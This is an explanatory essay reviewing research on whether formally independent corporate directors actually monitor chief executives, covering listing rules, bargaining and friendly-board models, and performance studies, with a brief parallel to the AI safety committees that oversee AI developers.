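# Do Formally Independent Directors Monitor Management? The Evidence and What It Means for AI Safety Committees

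## What counts as an independent director, and what monitoring would look like

An independent director is a board member who is not an employee of the company and has none of the financial or family ties to it that the applicable rule forbids. Stock exchanges and lawmakers rely on these directors to monitor the company's executives. They assume that a person without those ties will be willing to question and, if necessary, replace the chief executive. Researchers have tested this assumption for decades but have found it hard to settle, partly because directors do most of their work in private.

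### What a board does and who picks its members

A board of directors is meant to supervise a company's managers on behalf of its shareholders. In a large listed company, the shareholders are too many and too scattered to do this themselves, since anyone who did would do all the work and share the benefit with everybody else. So the board hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them, and it approves the biggest decisions, such as buying another company. Economists call the problem it addresses an agency problem, meaning that managers may be less careful with other people's money than the owners would be. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003), a survey of the economic research, treats the board as an imperfect solution that companies arrived at themselves. It notes that boards existed before any regulation required them,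 and that most are larger than the law requires.

Serving as an independent director is part-time work. Spencer Stuart (2025), an executive search firm, found in its yearly count of S&P 500 boards (about 500 of the largest US listed companies) that the average board had 10.7 members and met 7.1 times a year. Board committees, such as the audit committee that oversees the accounts, also meet separately. Even with these extra meetings, directors have to depend on the executives for much of what they know.

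Shareholders elect the directors but have little choice of candidates. They generally cannot nominate anyone themselves, as Walkling explains in *Director Appointments*. The sitting board makes the nominations, and its nominees almost always win. In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means warned that managers who controlled the nominations could "virtually dictate their own successors" (quoted in Hermalin and Weisbach). US exchange rules are now meant to prevent this by giving nominations to a committee of independent directors.

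Executives still recommend some of the independent directors who are meant to monitor them. Since 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has required companies to disclose who recommended each new independent director. *Searching for Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2025) examines those disclosures for 2010 to 2019. Companies named the source for only 5,590 of 20,746 appointments. Among those, search firms had recommended 42% of the new directors, sitting independent directors 29%, and the chief executive or other executives 20%. Ferri and colleagues think the true share for chief executives is higher, because companies seem less likely to name the source when it was the chief executive. Even among the search firms' candidates, 26% had a direct connection to the board, and in 70% of those cases the connection was to the chief executive.

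A director has two jobs, advising and monitoring. Spencer Stuart describes the board's purpose as "to oversee and advise management". Advising means lending the executives experience and contacts. Monitoring means checking and questioning them and, where needed, overruling or replacing them. Suppose a chief executive wants to buy a competitor. A director who suggests a better price or a banker to call is advising. One who asks whether the purchase makes sense for the shareholders, and votes against it if the answer is poor, is monitoring. The same person may do both, but skill at advising is no evidence of willingness to monitor. Surveys can blur the two. In a 2025 Spencer Stuart study, only 22% of chief executives said they received effective support from their boards, but that figure doesn't show how closely those boards monitored them.

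### The test, and how many directors pass it

A bright-line test decides independence by listed, checkable facts, such as recent employment or payments above a set sum, without judging the whole relationship. The New York Stock Exchange's listing manual (NYSE, 2026) contains a typical list. A director is not independent if the company employed them within the last three years or paid them more than $120,000 directly in any twelve months of that period. A director is also not independent if they now work for another business that trades heavily with the company, meaning payments above $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater. Most of the appeal of such a list is that two people who apply it to the same facts should reach the same answer.

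A director can have many ties to the company or its management without breaching the listed prohibitions. The $120,000 limit does not count the fees a director earns for sitting on the board, and Spencer Stuart puts average total compensation for a non-employee director in the S&P 500 at $336,352 a year. Owning a lot of the company's stock does not by itself disqualify a director either, because the exchange is concerned with independence from management, and a big shareholder may have good reason to be hard on management. The prohibitions also do not mention friendship, a shared school or the chief executive having suggested the director.

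NYSE also requires the board to look beyond the list and determine that the director has "no material relationship" with the company. It advises the board to consider all the relevant circumstances, so a close friendship could in principle disqualify a candidate. But the chief executive usually has a seat on the board that makes this decision.

Most of this framework dates from 2002 and 2003. After accounting scandals destroyed Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002. The Act dealt mainly with the audit committee and required all its members to be independent. The stock exchanges added wider requirements, which *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Linck, Netter and Yang, 2008) describes. They required a majority of the whole board to be independent, as well as every member of the committees that set pay and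 nominate directors, though Nasdaq allowed some flexibility on those two committees. The exchanges exempted some companies from these requirements, including "controlled" companies, where one person or group holds more than half the votes. The share of independent directors was already rising before the reforms, which makes the effect of the reforms harder to measure.

Most directors of listed US companies are now independent. Their average share of board seats was 69% in *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014), whose sample CFA Institute (2015) describes as large, mid-sized and smaller listed companies from 1996 to 2010. The share is higher in the S&P 500, where Spencer Stuart counted 84% in 2011 and 86% in 2021. Its latest full edition, from October 2025, also reports 86%, up from 78% twenty-seven years earlier. Since the largest companies were already at 78% in the late 1990s,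 company size probably explains much of the gap between 69% and 86%, along with the passage of time.

The share of independent directors on S&P 500 boards has little room to rise. On 65% of these boards, the chief executive is the only member who is not independent, which makes a board of average size about 91% independent. Mishra, in *Proxy Season 2026*, reports that independence has kept rising across large and smaller US companies but that the chief executive's own seat may limit further gains. Boards also change slowly. Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* counted 364 new independent directors, about 7% of all directors, and half of the boards appointed none. If nearly every large company has a board that is at least four-fifths independent, the share of independent directors is of little use to researchers comparing those boards.

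### The traces that monitoring leaves

Boards meet in private and seldom publish their minutes, so outsiders rarely see directors monitoring management. Researchers instead look for the effects that monitoring should have.

Dismissal of the chief executive is the plainest of these signs of monitoring. Researchers calculate turnover-performance sensitivity, which is how much more likely a chief executive is to lose the job when the company does badly. Suppose one group of boards dismisses 2 chief executives in 100 after good years and 8 in 100 after bad ones, while another group dismisses 2 and 3. The first group appears to monitor more closely. But companies often present firings as retirements, so researchers have to guess which departures were forced. Bad results can also be due to bad luck, and a quick dismissal is then a mistake, though it still raises the measured sensitivity. The measure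 also misses boards that prevent a bad year by talking the chief executive out of a ruinous plan.

Pay is easier to observe, since listed companies must publish it. The usual worry is that a chief executive's pay rises regardless of how the company does, so researchers look at both the amount and the pay-performance sensitivity, which is how much the executive's wealth changes when the share price changes. Coles and colleagues interpret higher pay without a matching rise in that sensitivity as a sign of weak monitoring. This is reasonable, but there are other possible explanations. The company may need to pay more to keep a good manager, and the board may deliberately weaken the link to the share price so that the manager will take on slow, risky research.

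Researchers study acquisitions because executives may enjoy running a bigger company even when shareholders lose by it. A common method is to check whether the buyer's share price falls when it announces the deal. But the price change reflects only investors' first guess about the deal. A bigger problem is that the method misses proposals that directors blocked before they were announced, so it may miss the most effective monitoring.

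A restatement is a company's correction of figures it has already published, and it is unclear whether better monitoring should lead to more restatements or fewer. Many restatements at one company suggest that nobody was checking the accounts. But somebody has to find an error before the company can correct it, so an audit committee that starts to do its job may produce more restatements for a while, and an inattentive committee may produce none.

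Recorded dissent, meaning a vote against a proposal or an objection in the minutes, is the measure closest to monitoring itself, but it is rare. Walkling notes that boards act as a body and tend to seek consensus, so a director with doubts may raise them privately with the chair before the meeting, and the proposal may change or disappear without anyone voting no. A reader therefore can't tell from a unanimous record whether the board argued everything out beforehand or never argued at all.

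The traces are unreliable in different ways, so a finding that appears in several of them deserves more trust than a finding that appears in only one. But nearly all of them measure how well a board serves shareholders. A board could dismiss underperforming executives promptly, set sensible pay and keep clean accounts while ignoring a danger to people outside the company.

### Why a correlation is not enough

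Many studies compare the make-up of the board directly with profits or with Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets, instead of looking for traces of monitoring. The main obstacle for these studies is endogeneity. A company's condition influences who is chosen for its board, so a correlation between the board's make-up and the company's results doesn't necessarily show what the board caused.

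A retailer that has lost money for two years might replace two executives on its board with two outsiders to calm angry investors. Suppose it loses money again the following year, as it would have done anyway. A researcher comparing companies in that year would see that the retailer had a more independent board and worse results than others, and could conclude that the outsiders did harm.

Hermalin and Weisbach write the problem down as a loop of three equations. Let c be a characteristic of the board (say, the share of outsiders), a an action it takes (say, dismissing the chief executive) and p the company's performance. Leaving out the time subscripts:

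- a = φc + ε
- p = βa + η
- c = μp + ξ

The letters φ, β and μ give the strength of each link, and ε, η and ξ stand for all other influences. Substituting the first equation into the second gives p = β(φc + ε) + η, which is what a study estimates when it relates board composition to profits. The estimate is sound only if c is unrelated to ε and η. The third equation gives reason to doubt this, since past performance helps determine who is on the board now. Many researchers respond by comparing this year's board with a later year's results, but this only partly solves the problem, because a company in trouble this year is often still in trouble the next.

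The bias may have a predictable direction. In the model Hermalin and Weisbach describe, poor results lead a company to add independent directors, while a chief executive who has done very well can bargain for a friendlier board. Both tendencies associate independent boards with weak results. If a study finds no correlation between board independence and performance, independence may therefore have no benefit, or it may have a real benefit that the bias cancels out.

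One way to address this problem is to use a natural experiment, a change imposed from outside, such as a new rule or a death, that alters some boards for reasons unrelated to their companies' performance. Walkling and two co-authors studied what happens when a board appoints somebody it already knows, using deaths among the executives and directors in the board's network. When a contact dies, the board has fewer familiar candidates and becomes more likely to appoint an unconnected director, and the company's profits did not affect the timing. Comparing these companies with others gives better evidence of cause than comparing boards that simply preferred friends or strangers. The method works only if the death doesn't affect the company in some other way, and losing a well-placed contact might also lose the company business.

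This matters for AI safety committees, the board committees or similar bodies that oversee the safety of an AI developer's models. A developer that picks members by checking them against a list of forbidden ties is assuming that people who pass will say no to management when they should. If they don't, the harm could fall on people who own no shares in the company.

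## Theories of why an independent director might not monitor

A director can pass every bright-line test of independence and still have good reasons not to monitor the chief executive. Economists have modelled several of these reasons since the 1990s. The models differ on whether the problem starts with the chief executive or the director, and on whether it harms shareholders.

### How a successful chief executive bargains for a friendlier board

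The best-known model comes from Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*. Nobody in it is corrupt or lazy. The board does not know how able its chief executive is and has to work it out from results. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, set out the order of events:

1. The company produces some results, and the board revises its estimate of the chief executive's ability.
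2. The board either hires a replacement or keeps the chief executive. If it keeps them, the two sides bargain over salary and over who will sit on the board.
3. The board decides whether to monitor, which here means paying a cost to learn more about the chief executive's ability.
4. If the news is bad enough, the board replaces the chief executive.
5. The company earns its final profits, which depend on the ability of whoever is then in charge.

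The chief executive would rather the board skipped step 3, because more information can only raise a sitting chief executive's risk of losing the job. Whether the board agrees to skip it depends on how hard the chief executive would be to replace. After poor results the board can look for someone else, but after very good results both sides know that a replacement would probably be worse.

A chief executive in this position could ask for money instead, and gets some. But the board concedes independence more readily than pay, because the directors think their present degree of independence is about right, and a small move away from the best level does little harm. Suppose a shift of size x lowers the board's payoff by x², while a pay rise of size x lowers it by x. A shift of 0.1 then lowers the payoff by 0.01, and a pay rise of 0.1 lowers it by ten times as much.

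The board also has less to gain from monitoring somebody with a long record. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, give the standard rule for how an employer should update its estimate of ability after t years:

estimate = (τ₀α₀ + tηs̄) / (τ₀ + tη)

Here α₀ is the starting estimate, τ₀ is how sure the board was of it, s̄ is the average yearly result and η is how reliable each year's result is. Suppose α₀ is zero, meaning as good as an average replacement, and τ₀ equals η, so the starting estimate counts for as much as one year's results. Suppose also that the chief executive earns the company $20 million a year more than a replacement would. The estimate is $10 million after one year (20 divided by 2) and $16 million after four (80 divided by 5). The board could pay for one more report, as reliable as a year's results. To bring the estimate below zero, that report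 would have to be worse than minus $20 million after one year, or minus $80 million after four. The board will hardly ever receive a report as bad as the second, so after four years it gives up little by agreeing not to look for one.

### What monitoring costs the director

The bargain works only if some directors are less willing to monitor than others. Economists call this unwillingness a distaste for monitoring. The term covers all the personal disadvantages of checking on the chief executive, including lost time, awkwardness and perhaps the loss of a friendship or the board seat. Adams and colleagues define a director as less independent the stronger this distaste is. Professional ties, social ties or the chief executive's power over the director can increase it.

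Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the chief executive is unfit for the job, and that keeping an unfit one would cost shareholders $30 million. An inquiry that would settle the matter is then worth $6 million to them. A director might gain 1% of that, or $60,000, through her own shares and her reputation. She asks for the inquiry if it costs her the equivalent of $20,000 in time and unpleasantness, but keeps quiet if it costs her $100,000, though her formal status is the same in both cases. When she keeps quiet, the shareholders lose $6 million on average. If the chief executive's record is so good that the chance of unfitness is only one in fifty, the inquiry is worth $6,000 to her, and she keeps quiet even at the lower cost.

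A personal cost of $100,000 is plausible. At the average pay of an S&P 500 director, a 10% chance of losing the seat three years early has an expected cost of about that much. A director who needs the fee has more reason to fear losing the seat than one who doesn't, though both may be independent under the rules.

The economist Vincent Warther showed in 1998 how directors' fear of losing their seats can keep a whole board silent. As Adams and colleagues describe his model, each director privately learns something about the chief executive. A director who criticizes the chief executive risks losing the seat if the others disagree. Several directors may therefore have the same doubts but say nothing, because none knows that the others would agree.

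Concern for their reputation could encourage or discourage directors from monitoring. The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued that outside directors want to be known as expert monitors, but Hermalin and Weisbach point out in their 2003 survey that a reputation for not making trouble for chief executives is valuable too. The second reputation is presumably worth more where executives have a large say in filling board seats. Directors also have a financial reason to guard against fraud. Enron's directors paid investors $13 million of their own money and WorldCom's paid $18 million, according to Adams and colleagues. But the risk of such payments gives directors much less reason to question an ordinary bad acquisition.

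Some directors are willing to monitor but are too busy or don't know enough. Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) argue in *The Quad Model for Identifying a Corporate Director's Potential for Effective Monitoring* that directors are much more likely to monitor well when they combine independence, expertise in the matter at hand, motivation and "bandwidth", which is roughly the time and attention to do the work. A bright-line test covers only the first of these four qualities. The model applies separately to each subject, so a director who is good at checking the accounts may be no use on another question.

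Wagner (2007), in *Director independence as strategic behavior*, treats independence as something a director chooses whether to exercise. In his model, a board is loyal when it approves a project that loses money but benefits the chief executive personally. He finds that a chief executive can obtain this loyalty more easily from a less competent board, but loses the help that competent directors would have given with other decisions.

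### When a friendly board might serve shareholders better

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argue in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) that a director's reluctance to monitor can benefit shareholders, whereas the theories above treat it as a loss or, at best, a small concession. Advising and monitoring both depend on information that the chief executive holds. A chief executive who shares it gets better advice, but the board can then also see when to overrule them, so sharing is riskier with a tougher board.

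As an invented example, suppose good advice on a planned acquisition is worth 2 to the chief executive, and being overruled by the board would be a loss of 10. A friendly board that knew the facts would overrule the plan 10% of the time, an expected loss of 1, so the chief executive shares the facts. A tough board would overrule it 40% of the time, an expected loss of 4, so the chief executive withholds them. The tough board is willing to step in, but without the facts it can't tell when it should, and it can't give useful advice. Shareholders may therefore do better with the friendly board. They would not want the friendliest board possible, though, because a board that never overruled the chief executive would not stop a bad plan even when it knew the facts.

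This argument depends on one board both advising and monitoring. Adams and Ferreira find less reason to want friendly monitors in a two-board system such as Germany's, where a separate supervisory board does the monitoring. The argument also depends on the chief executive controlling what the board learns. If directors had their own source of information, they would lose much less by being tough.

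Other economists have identified different drawbacks of a strong board. In a model by Andres Almazan and Javier Suarez, which Adams and colleagues explain, a chief executive can do extra work that makes the company's current strategy more likely to succeed. A strong board can later take back the reward for this work by threatening to hire somebody else, and a chief executive who expects this doesn't do the work. A weak board can't credibly threaten to replace a chief executive who has done the work, so the chief executive can expect to keep the reward and has a reason to do the work.

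Closer monitoring can also make chief executives more expensive. Hermalin and Weisbach's model in *Assessing Managerial Ability* shows that chief executives will want compensation for a higher risk of dismissal. One who would lose $5 million if dismissed would want $300,000 more if the chance of dismissal rose from 4% to 10%. High pay could therefore result from close monitoring as well as from a weak board.

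### Predictions that tell the theories apart

The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried offered a less charitable theory than the bargaining model in *Pay without Performance* (2004), arguing that executives have more power over boards than their merits justify. On this view, often called board capture, a chief executive gets a friendly board by controlling the nominations. Both theories imply that a board will become less independent the longer the chief executive stays, so finding such a decline would not show which is right.

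| Theory | What should happen on the board | What should happen to the share price if a powerful chief executive dies suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Independence rises when a new chief executive arrives, then falls, and falls fastest after results that show ability | It falls, because the chief executive was unusually able |
| Capture | Independence falls over time even if the good results were luck | It rises, because the board could not or would not remove them |
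| Friendly boards | Companies keep more insiders on the board when the chief executive most needs advice | No clear prediction |
| Directors' own incentives | The membership need not change, as the same directors go quiet when speaking would cost them most | No clear prediction |

Hermalin and Weisbach drew eight predictions from their model. In 2003 they judged that the evidence strongly supported five, including that boards add independent directors after poor results and become less independent over a chief executive's tenure. They knew of no tests of the other three, including the prediction that a company's board should keep much the same character for a long time.

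The evidence that board independence declines over a chief executive's tenure was weaker than this suggests. In the research that Adams and colleagues review, Boone and co-authors found less independent boards under longer-serving chief executives, but Baker and Gompers found no significant relationship. Both studies compared different companies. A company that keeps its chief executives for decades may also prefer insiders on its board, in which case neither the long tenure nor the less independent board caused the other.

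### A test on boards from 1918 to 2011

Graham, Kim and Leary (2019), in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, dealt with this by following the same companies across successive chief executives. They used old investors' manuals and later databases to collect the names of directors and officers of companies on two US exchanges between 1918 and 2011. This gave them 87,734 yearly observations and more than 10,000 changes of chief executive. They counted a director as independent if the person had never been an officer of the company and did not share the chief executive's surname. The manuals did not record business ties, so the company's banker or lawyer could count as independent under this definition, which is looser than current listing rules.

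Their results depended on the method and the years covered. For 1996 to 2011, a comparison across companies showed independence falling by about 0.32 percentage points for each year of the chief executive's tenure, but the relationship disappeared when they looked only at changes within each company. Over the whole period, independence did fall within companies, by about 0.15 points a year. They also found that independence rose by about 0.58 points when an insider took over as chief executive.

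The decline came mostly under chief executives whose early results beat those of their industry, and good results across the industry did not produce it. This favours bargaining over capture, since a chief executive who simply controlled the board would not have needed to outperform competitors. Longer-serving chief executives also earned more, were more likely to chair the board, and were less likely to leave after poor share returns.

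These effects point in the direction that the bargaining model predicts, but they are tiny. Graham and colleagues calculate that on a board of ten it would take about 70 more years of tenure to turn one independent seat into a dependent one. A board's independence when the company first appeared in the data was a much better predictor, explaining 38% of the variation between boards ten years later. Hermalin and Weisbach's model had predicted such persistence, but not how strong it would be. Part of the rise in independence when a new chief executive arrives may have a simpler cause. Companies sometimes put internal candidates for the job on the board, and those who are passed over then leave. When Graham and colleagues excluded insiders who had joined the board shortly before the change of chief executive and left when it happened, most of the rise disappeared, but the later decline remained.

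When companies hired a chief executive from outside, board independence fell by 2.8 points in the year the executive arrived and recovered most of that over the next six years. The bargaining model predicts a rise instead, because a board knows least about an outsider and so should want more monitoring. Adams and Ferreira's emphasis on advice fits this better, because a newcomer needs advice from people who know the company.

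Share price reactions also fit the bargaining model poorly. Graham and colleagues examined 336 cases between 1950 and 2011 in which a chief executive died or left because of serious illness. When the chief executive had been long-serving, the board's chair or the company's founder, the share price did about 3 percentage points better around the announcement than it did for less powerful chief executives. Investors apparently did not think the company had lost somebody irreplaceable. Capture would predict this, but the result doesn't rule out bargaining. A chief executive could earn a friendly board by merit and then stay too long, or the company might have been freed from generous pay it had promised for the future.

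The decline in independence was also no longer detectable after 2002, when the exchanges began to require majority-independent boards. But over the same years, the link between a chief executive's tenure and the likelihood of also chairing the board grew stronger. Hermalin and Weisbach had argued in 1998 that reforms would change little if they did not change the bargaining itself. Graham and colleagues think chief executives may have been gaining influence by chairing the board because the rules now kept them from gaining it through less independent boards. If so, a researcher who counted only independent directors would have seen boards getting stronger and missed the influence chief executives gained as chairs.

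## Studies comparing the share of independent directors with company performance

Many researchers have checked whether companies with a larger share of independent directors perform better. Most found that they don't. But a company's performance also affects who is on its board (the endogeneity problem), and researchers who have tried to correct for this disagree about whether independent directors improve performance.

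### The early comparisons

Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, compared the board independence of 934 of the largest US companies with the companies' performance from 1985 to 1995. They scored each board as its fraction of independent directors minus its fraction of insiders. A ten-member board with seven independent directors, two executives and the company's outside lawyer would score 0.5 (0.7 minus 0.2). Companies with higher scores did not perform better over the long term. Companies with low profits tended to make their boards more independent, but Bhagat and Black found no evidence that doing so helped.

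The 2003 survey by Hermalin and Weisbach lists four other studies, published between 1983 and 1998, that also found no significant relation between accounting profits and the share of outside directors. The evidence from share prices is slightly more favorable to outside directors. Rosenstein and Wyatt found in 1990 that a company's shares rose by about 0.2% on average when it announced a new outside director. In some of their later tests, though, shares also rose when a company added an insider, so investors may just have liked that the company was changing its board.

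A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, which makes a small relation easier to detect. *Meta-analytic reviews of board composition, leadership structure, and financial performance* (Dalton, Daily and colleagues, 1998) found little consistency among earlier studies and an average relation near zero between the share of independent directors and company performance. A 2000 meta-analysis by Rhoades and co-authors found at most a very small positive relation. *No Return on Independence*, an article in Chief Executive magazine, reports no relation at either small or large companies, whether performance is measured by accounting profits or share returns.

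Averaging the studies removes random error but not a bias they share, such as the bias from endogeneity. Hasija, Zaandam and colleagues (2026), in *A Process Model of Board Characteristics and Firm Financial Performance*, use the pooled correlations to estimate a model of the steps that might lead from a board's make-up to its company's results. This can help researchers see which step fails, but the correlations still come from companies that chose their own boards.

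### How a real benefit can disappear

Suppose that having a mostly independent board raises a company's return on assets (its yearly operating profit divided by its assets) by 2 percentage points. Of 200 companies, 100 are healthy and would earn 10% without such a board, and 100 are troubled and would earn 5%. Investors press the troubled companies to appoint outsiders, so 70 of them have mostly independent boards, compared with 30 of the healthy ones.

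| | Independent board | Other board |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy companies | 30 companies earning 12% | 70 companies earning 10% |
| Troubled companies | 70 companies earning 7% | 30 companies earning 5% |
| Average return | 8.5% | 8.5% |

A researcher who compares the two averages finds no difference, although every company with an independent board earns 2 points more than it would without one. If the pressure were a little stronger, so that 80 troubled companies and only 20 healthy ones had independent boards, companies with independent boards would average 8% and the others 9%, and the researcher would conclude that independent directors do harm.

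Comparing companies in similar health gives the right answer in this example. In practice, nobody can observe a company's health directly, and past profits are only a rough guide to it.

### Letting past performance shape the board

*Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance*, by Wintoki, Linck and Netter, is the most thorough attempt to deal with this problem. They applied several statistical methods to the same set of about 6,000 US companies, using data from every second year between 1991 and 2003.

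A simple comparison by Wintoki and colleagues suggested that independent directors were harmful. A board with 10 percentage points more outside directors was associated with a return on assets about 0.27 percentage points lower, after controlling for factors such as company size and debt. They then compared each company with its own average over the period. This method, called fixed effects, removes the influence of lasting differences between companies, such as unusually able managers. In this comparison, the same increase in outside directors was associated with a return 0.20 percentage points higher. Both results were statistically significant.

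They think both the simple comparison and the fixed-effects result are wrong. The simple comparison makes independent boards look bad because able chief executives produce good results and also bargain for less independent boards, as in Hermalin and Weisbach's theory. The fixed-effects result is too favorable because companies change their boards in response to past results. Suppose companies A and B both earn 8% on average over two periods. A happens to earn 10% in the first period and B earns 6%. After its good start, A lets its board become less independent, while B adds outsiders. Since both companies average 8%, A must earn 6% in the second period and B must earn 10%. B now has the more independent board and the better results, but its results improved because its luck evened out, not because its board changed.

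To avoid both errors, Wintoki and colleagues added past profits to the equation:

profit now = α + κ₁(profit two years ago) + κ₂(profit four years ago) + β(board) + γ(other traits) + η + ε

Here β is the effect of the board, η stands for the company's lasting traits and ε for everything unexpected. Adding past profits to the equation made the apparent harm disappear, even without accounting for η. The estimate for 10 more points of independence went from −0.27 to +0.06, which is not distinguishable from zero. The share of variation in current profits that the equation explained also rose from 27% to 41%.

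Their full method also removes η. Because boards and profits might influence each other in the same year, it uses instruments, which are variables that help predict a company's board but have no separate effect on its current profits. The instruments were the company's board, profits and other traits from six and eight years earlier. The researchers assumed that anything important about those years would already show up in more recent profits, so the old figures could affect current profits only through the current board and the other traits in the equation. This method gave an estimate of −0.11 points, again not distinguishable from zero.

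This result is imprecise. The reported figures imply a 95% range of roughly −1.6 to +1.4 percentage points of return on assets for a 10-point increase in the share of independent directors. The full method therefore can't rule out an effect of 1 point in either direction, which would matter a great deal to shareholders. The method also fails if Wintoki and colleagues left out a factor that changes over time and affects both boards and profits. They simulated this problem and found that, with 1,000 companies, their checks would usually miss a bias of up to about 12%. They consider natural experiments better evidence where available.

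### Studies that found an effect

In *Director Ownership, Governance and Performance* (2010), Bhagat and Bolton studied between 1,000 and 1,400 large US companies a year from 1998 to 2007. Companies with more independent boards had a lower return on assets before 2002, but a higher one from 2003, after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms. The later result came from companies that had just increased their number of independent directors. Bhagat and Bolton found no consistent relation between board independence and share returns or Tobin's q in either period.

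The change of sign might mean that the reforms made independent directors more effective, but the estimates behind it are hard to believe. For 1998 to 2001, they imply that 10 more points of independence would lower a company's return on assets by about 7.4 points, when the average return was 12.6%. The choice of instruments probably caused this. Bhagat and Bolton predicted independence from the percentage of the company's shares that directors owned and the percentage of directors who were chief executives. Either could affect profits directly, and Bhagat and Bolton themselves argue that directors with more money in the company's shares do a better job. They admit that finding instruments that are valid in theory is "close to impossible" here.

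The published version of *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2013) added a test covering 2000 to 2005 as a single period. It showed no significant relation, as Duchin and two co-authors had found for the same years in their study of the rule changes. Bhagat and Bolton suggest that the negative and positive periods cancelled out. If so, some of the zero results in this field may be averages over years in which independent directors had different effects.

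Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Masulis (2011) used a more convincing instrument in *The Supply of Corporate Directors and Board Independence*. They noticed that small and medium-sized companies recruit many of their directors locally, because busy executives are reluctant to travel to the board meetings of little-known companies. A company with many other headquarters nearby can therefore find independent directors more easily. They counted the non-financial companies headquartered within 60 miles of each company, leaving out those in the same industry, and used this count to predict each board's independence. Their data covered 1996 to 2006 and came from the S&P 1500, an index of large, mid-sized and smaller US companies. They dropped the largest quarter because those companies can recruit from anywhere.

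Knyazeva and colleagues found that a rise of 17.5 percentage points in the share of independent directors, a typical difference between companies in their sample, raised return on assets by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points (the median was 14%). It also raised the ratio of market value to book value by about 0.16 (the median was 1.66). When they ran a simple comparison on the same companies, they found almost no relationship, as most earlier researchers had.

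The table below puts the three sets of estimates on the same scale. It shows how many percentage points higher or lower a company's return on assets would be with 10 more points of independence.

| Study | Simple comparison | After correcting for how companies choose boards |
|---|---|---|
| Wintoki and colleagues, 1991–2003 | −0.27 | −0.11 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Bhagat and Bolton, 1998–2001 | −0.27 | −7.4 |
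| Bhagat and Bolton, 2003–2007 | +0.14 (not distinguishable from zero) | +1.8 |
| Knyazeva and colleagues, 1996–2006 | About 0 | +0.7 to +1.0 |

In simple comparisons, the relationship between the share of independent directors and company performance is always close to zero. Most of the disagreement between studies comes from the statistical corrections they apply. The positive estimates by Knyazeva and colleagues lie well inside the range that Wintoki and colleagues could not exclude, so both studies could be right, although they are often taken to conflict.

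Knyazeva and colleagues could be wrong if having many headquarters nearby helps a company in some other way. They argue that most companies settled on a location long before choosing their present boards, and their result about boards held up when they controlled for local education, unemployment and population density. But they concede that nobody can prove an instrument like this valid. In their data, companies near many headquarters had more independent directors, but those directors were also more likely to be experienced executives, so some of the benefit could come from the directors' experience rather than their independence.

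### Boards with only one insider

Even if independent directors help on average, a company could have too many of them. Faleye (2015), in *The costs of a (nearly) fully independent board*, studied boards on which the chief executive is the only employee. The share of such boards in his sample of 2,900 companies rose from 36% in 1998 to 70% in 2011. He controlled for the overall share of independent directors, so his study tests something different from the comparisons above.

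Companies where the chief executive was the only executive on the board had a return on assets 0.78 points lower than other companies, against an average of 9.7%, and a Tobin's q 4.2% lower. Faleye's main explanation is that the board loses direct contact with other senior executives and has to rely on what the chief executive passes on. If this is right, the damage should be greatest where outsiders find the business hard to assess and the company has little need of their advice. He found a reduction of 0.88 points in companies that met both conditions and 0.47 points in the rest. He also found that chief executives promoted from within did worse if they had never sat on the board, but only for their first two years, which suggests they had to learn on the job what those with board experience already knew.

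Poor results could have led companies to remove insiders, rather than the removals causing the poor results. Faleye replies that these boards became more common every year, while average profits rose and fell. Falling profits therefore did not drive the general trend, but struggling companies may still have made the change earlier than others. His result held in a range of further tests.

Faleye cites research on 250 large companies by Joseph and co-authors, who found that powerful chief executives were more likely to adopt a board on which they were the only insider when it suited their interests. A chief executive in that position controls most of what the directors hear, and no other executive is on the board to contradict them. Such a board scores very well on formal independence but may be poorly placed to monitor management.

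### What a weak relation could mean

These studies make it hard to claim that adding formally independent directors reliably raises profits. They are much less useful for explaining why it might not, because at least four explanations are possible and comparing profits alone cannot rule out any of them.

Independent directors probably monitor management at least some of the time. The strongest evidence comes from studies of what boards do, which Hermalin and Weisbach consider cleaner than studies of profits because fewer other things affect the outcome. They report that boards dominated by outsiders are more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. They also describe a study of acquisitions by Byrd and Hickman, in which the buyer's shares fell by 1.86% when fewer than half of its directors were independent and by only 0.07% otherwise. Bhagat and Bolton found that more independent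 boards were more likely to dismiss the chief executive after poor share returns, both before and after 2002, although the relation between independence and profits changed sign. But the outsiders may not have caused these differences, because boards that already wanted to be tough may have recruited more of them.

Another possibility is that independent directors monitor well but give worse advice. If better monitoring adds 1 point to a company's return on assets and losing inside knowledge subtracts 1 point, board independence will show no relation to profits even though the board monitors well. Faleye's results fit this explanation. So does Renée Adams's finding, mentioned by Wintoki and colleagues, that financial companies that needed government bailouts in the 2008 crisis had more independent boards than those that didn't. Adams suggested that many of their independent directors knew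 too little about banking. Profits combine the effects of advice and monitoring, so comparing profits can't separate them. Directors who stopped a profitable but dangerous product would also look worse on these measures than directors who let it through.

Companies may also have already chosen the share of independent directors that suits them best. Suppose a company's return is v − k(c − c*)², where c is its share of independent directors, c* is the share that suits it best, and v covers everything else. If one company does best at 60% and another at 90%, and each has that share, the squared term is zero for both and a researcher will find no relation between independence and returns. But a rule that moved both companies to 75% would lower each one's return by 0.9 points, if k is 0.004 and the shares are in percentage points.

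This explanation can't be true of every company if Faleye is right that many have removed too many insiders. He suggests that these companies didn't know the drawbacks, or were responding to pressure from regulators and activist shareholders. The results from Knyazeva and colleagues are easier to reconcile with the explanation, because a company may choose sensibly from the candidates it can get and still have fewer independent directors than it would like.

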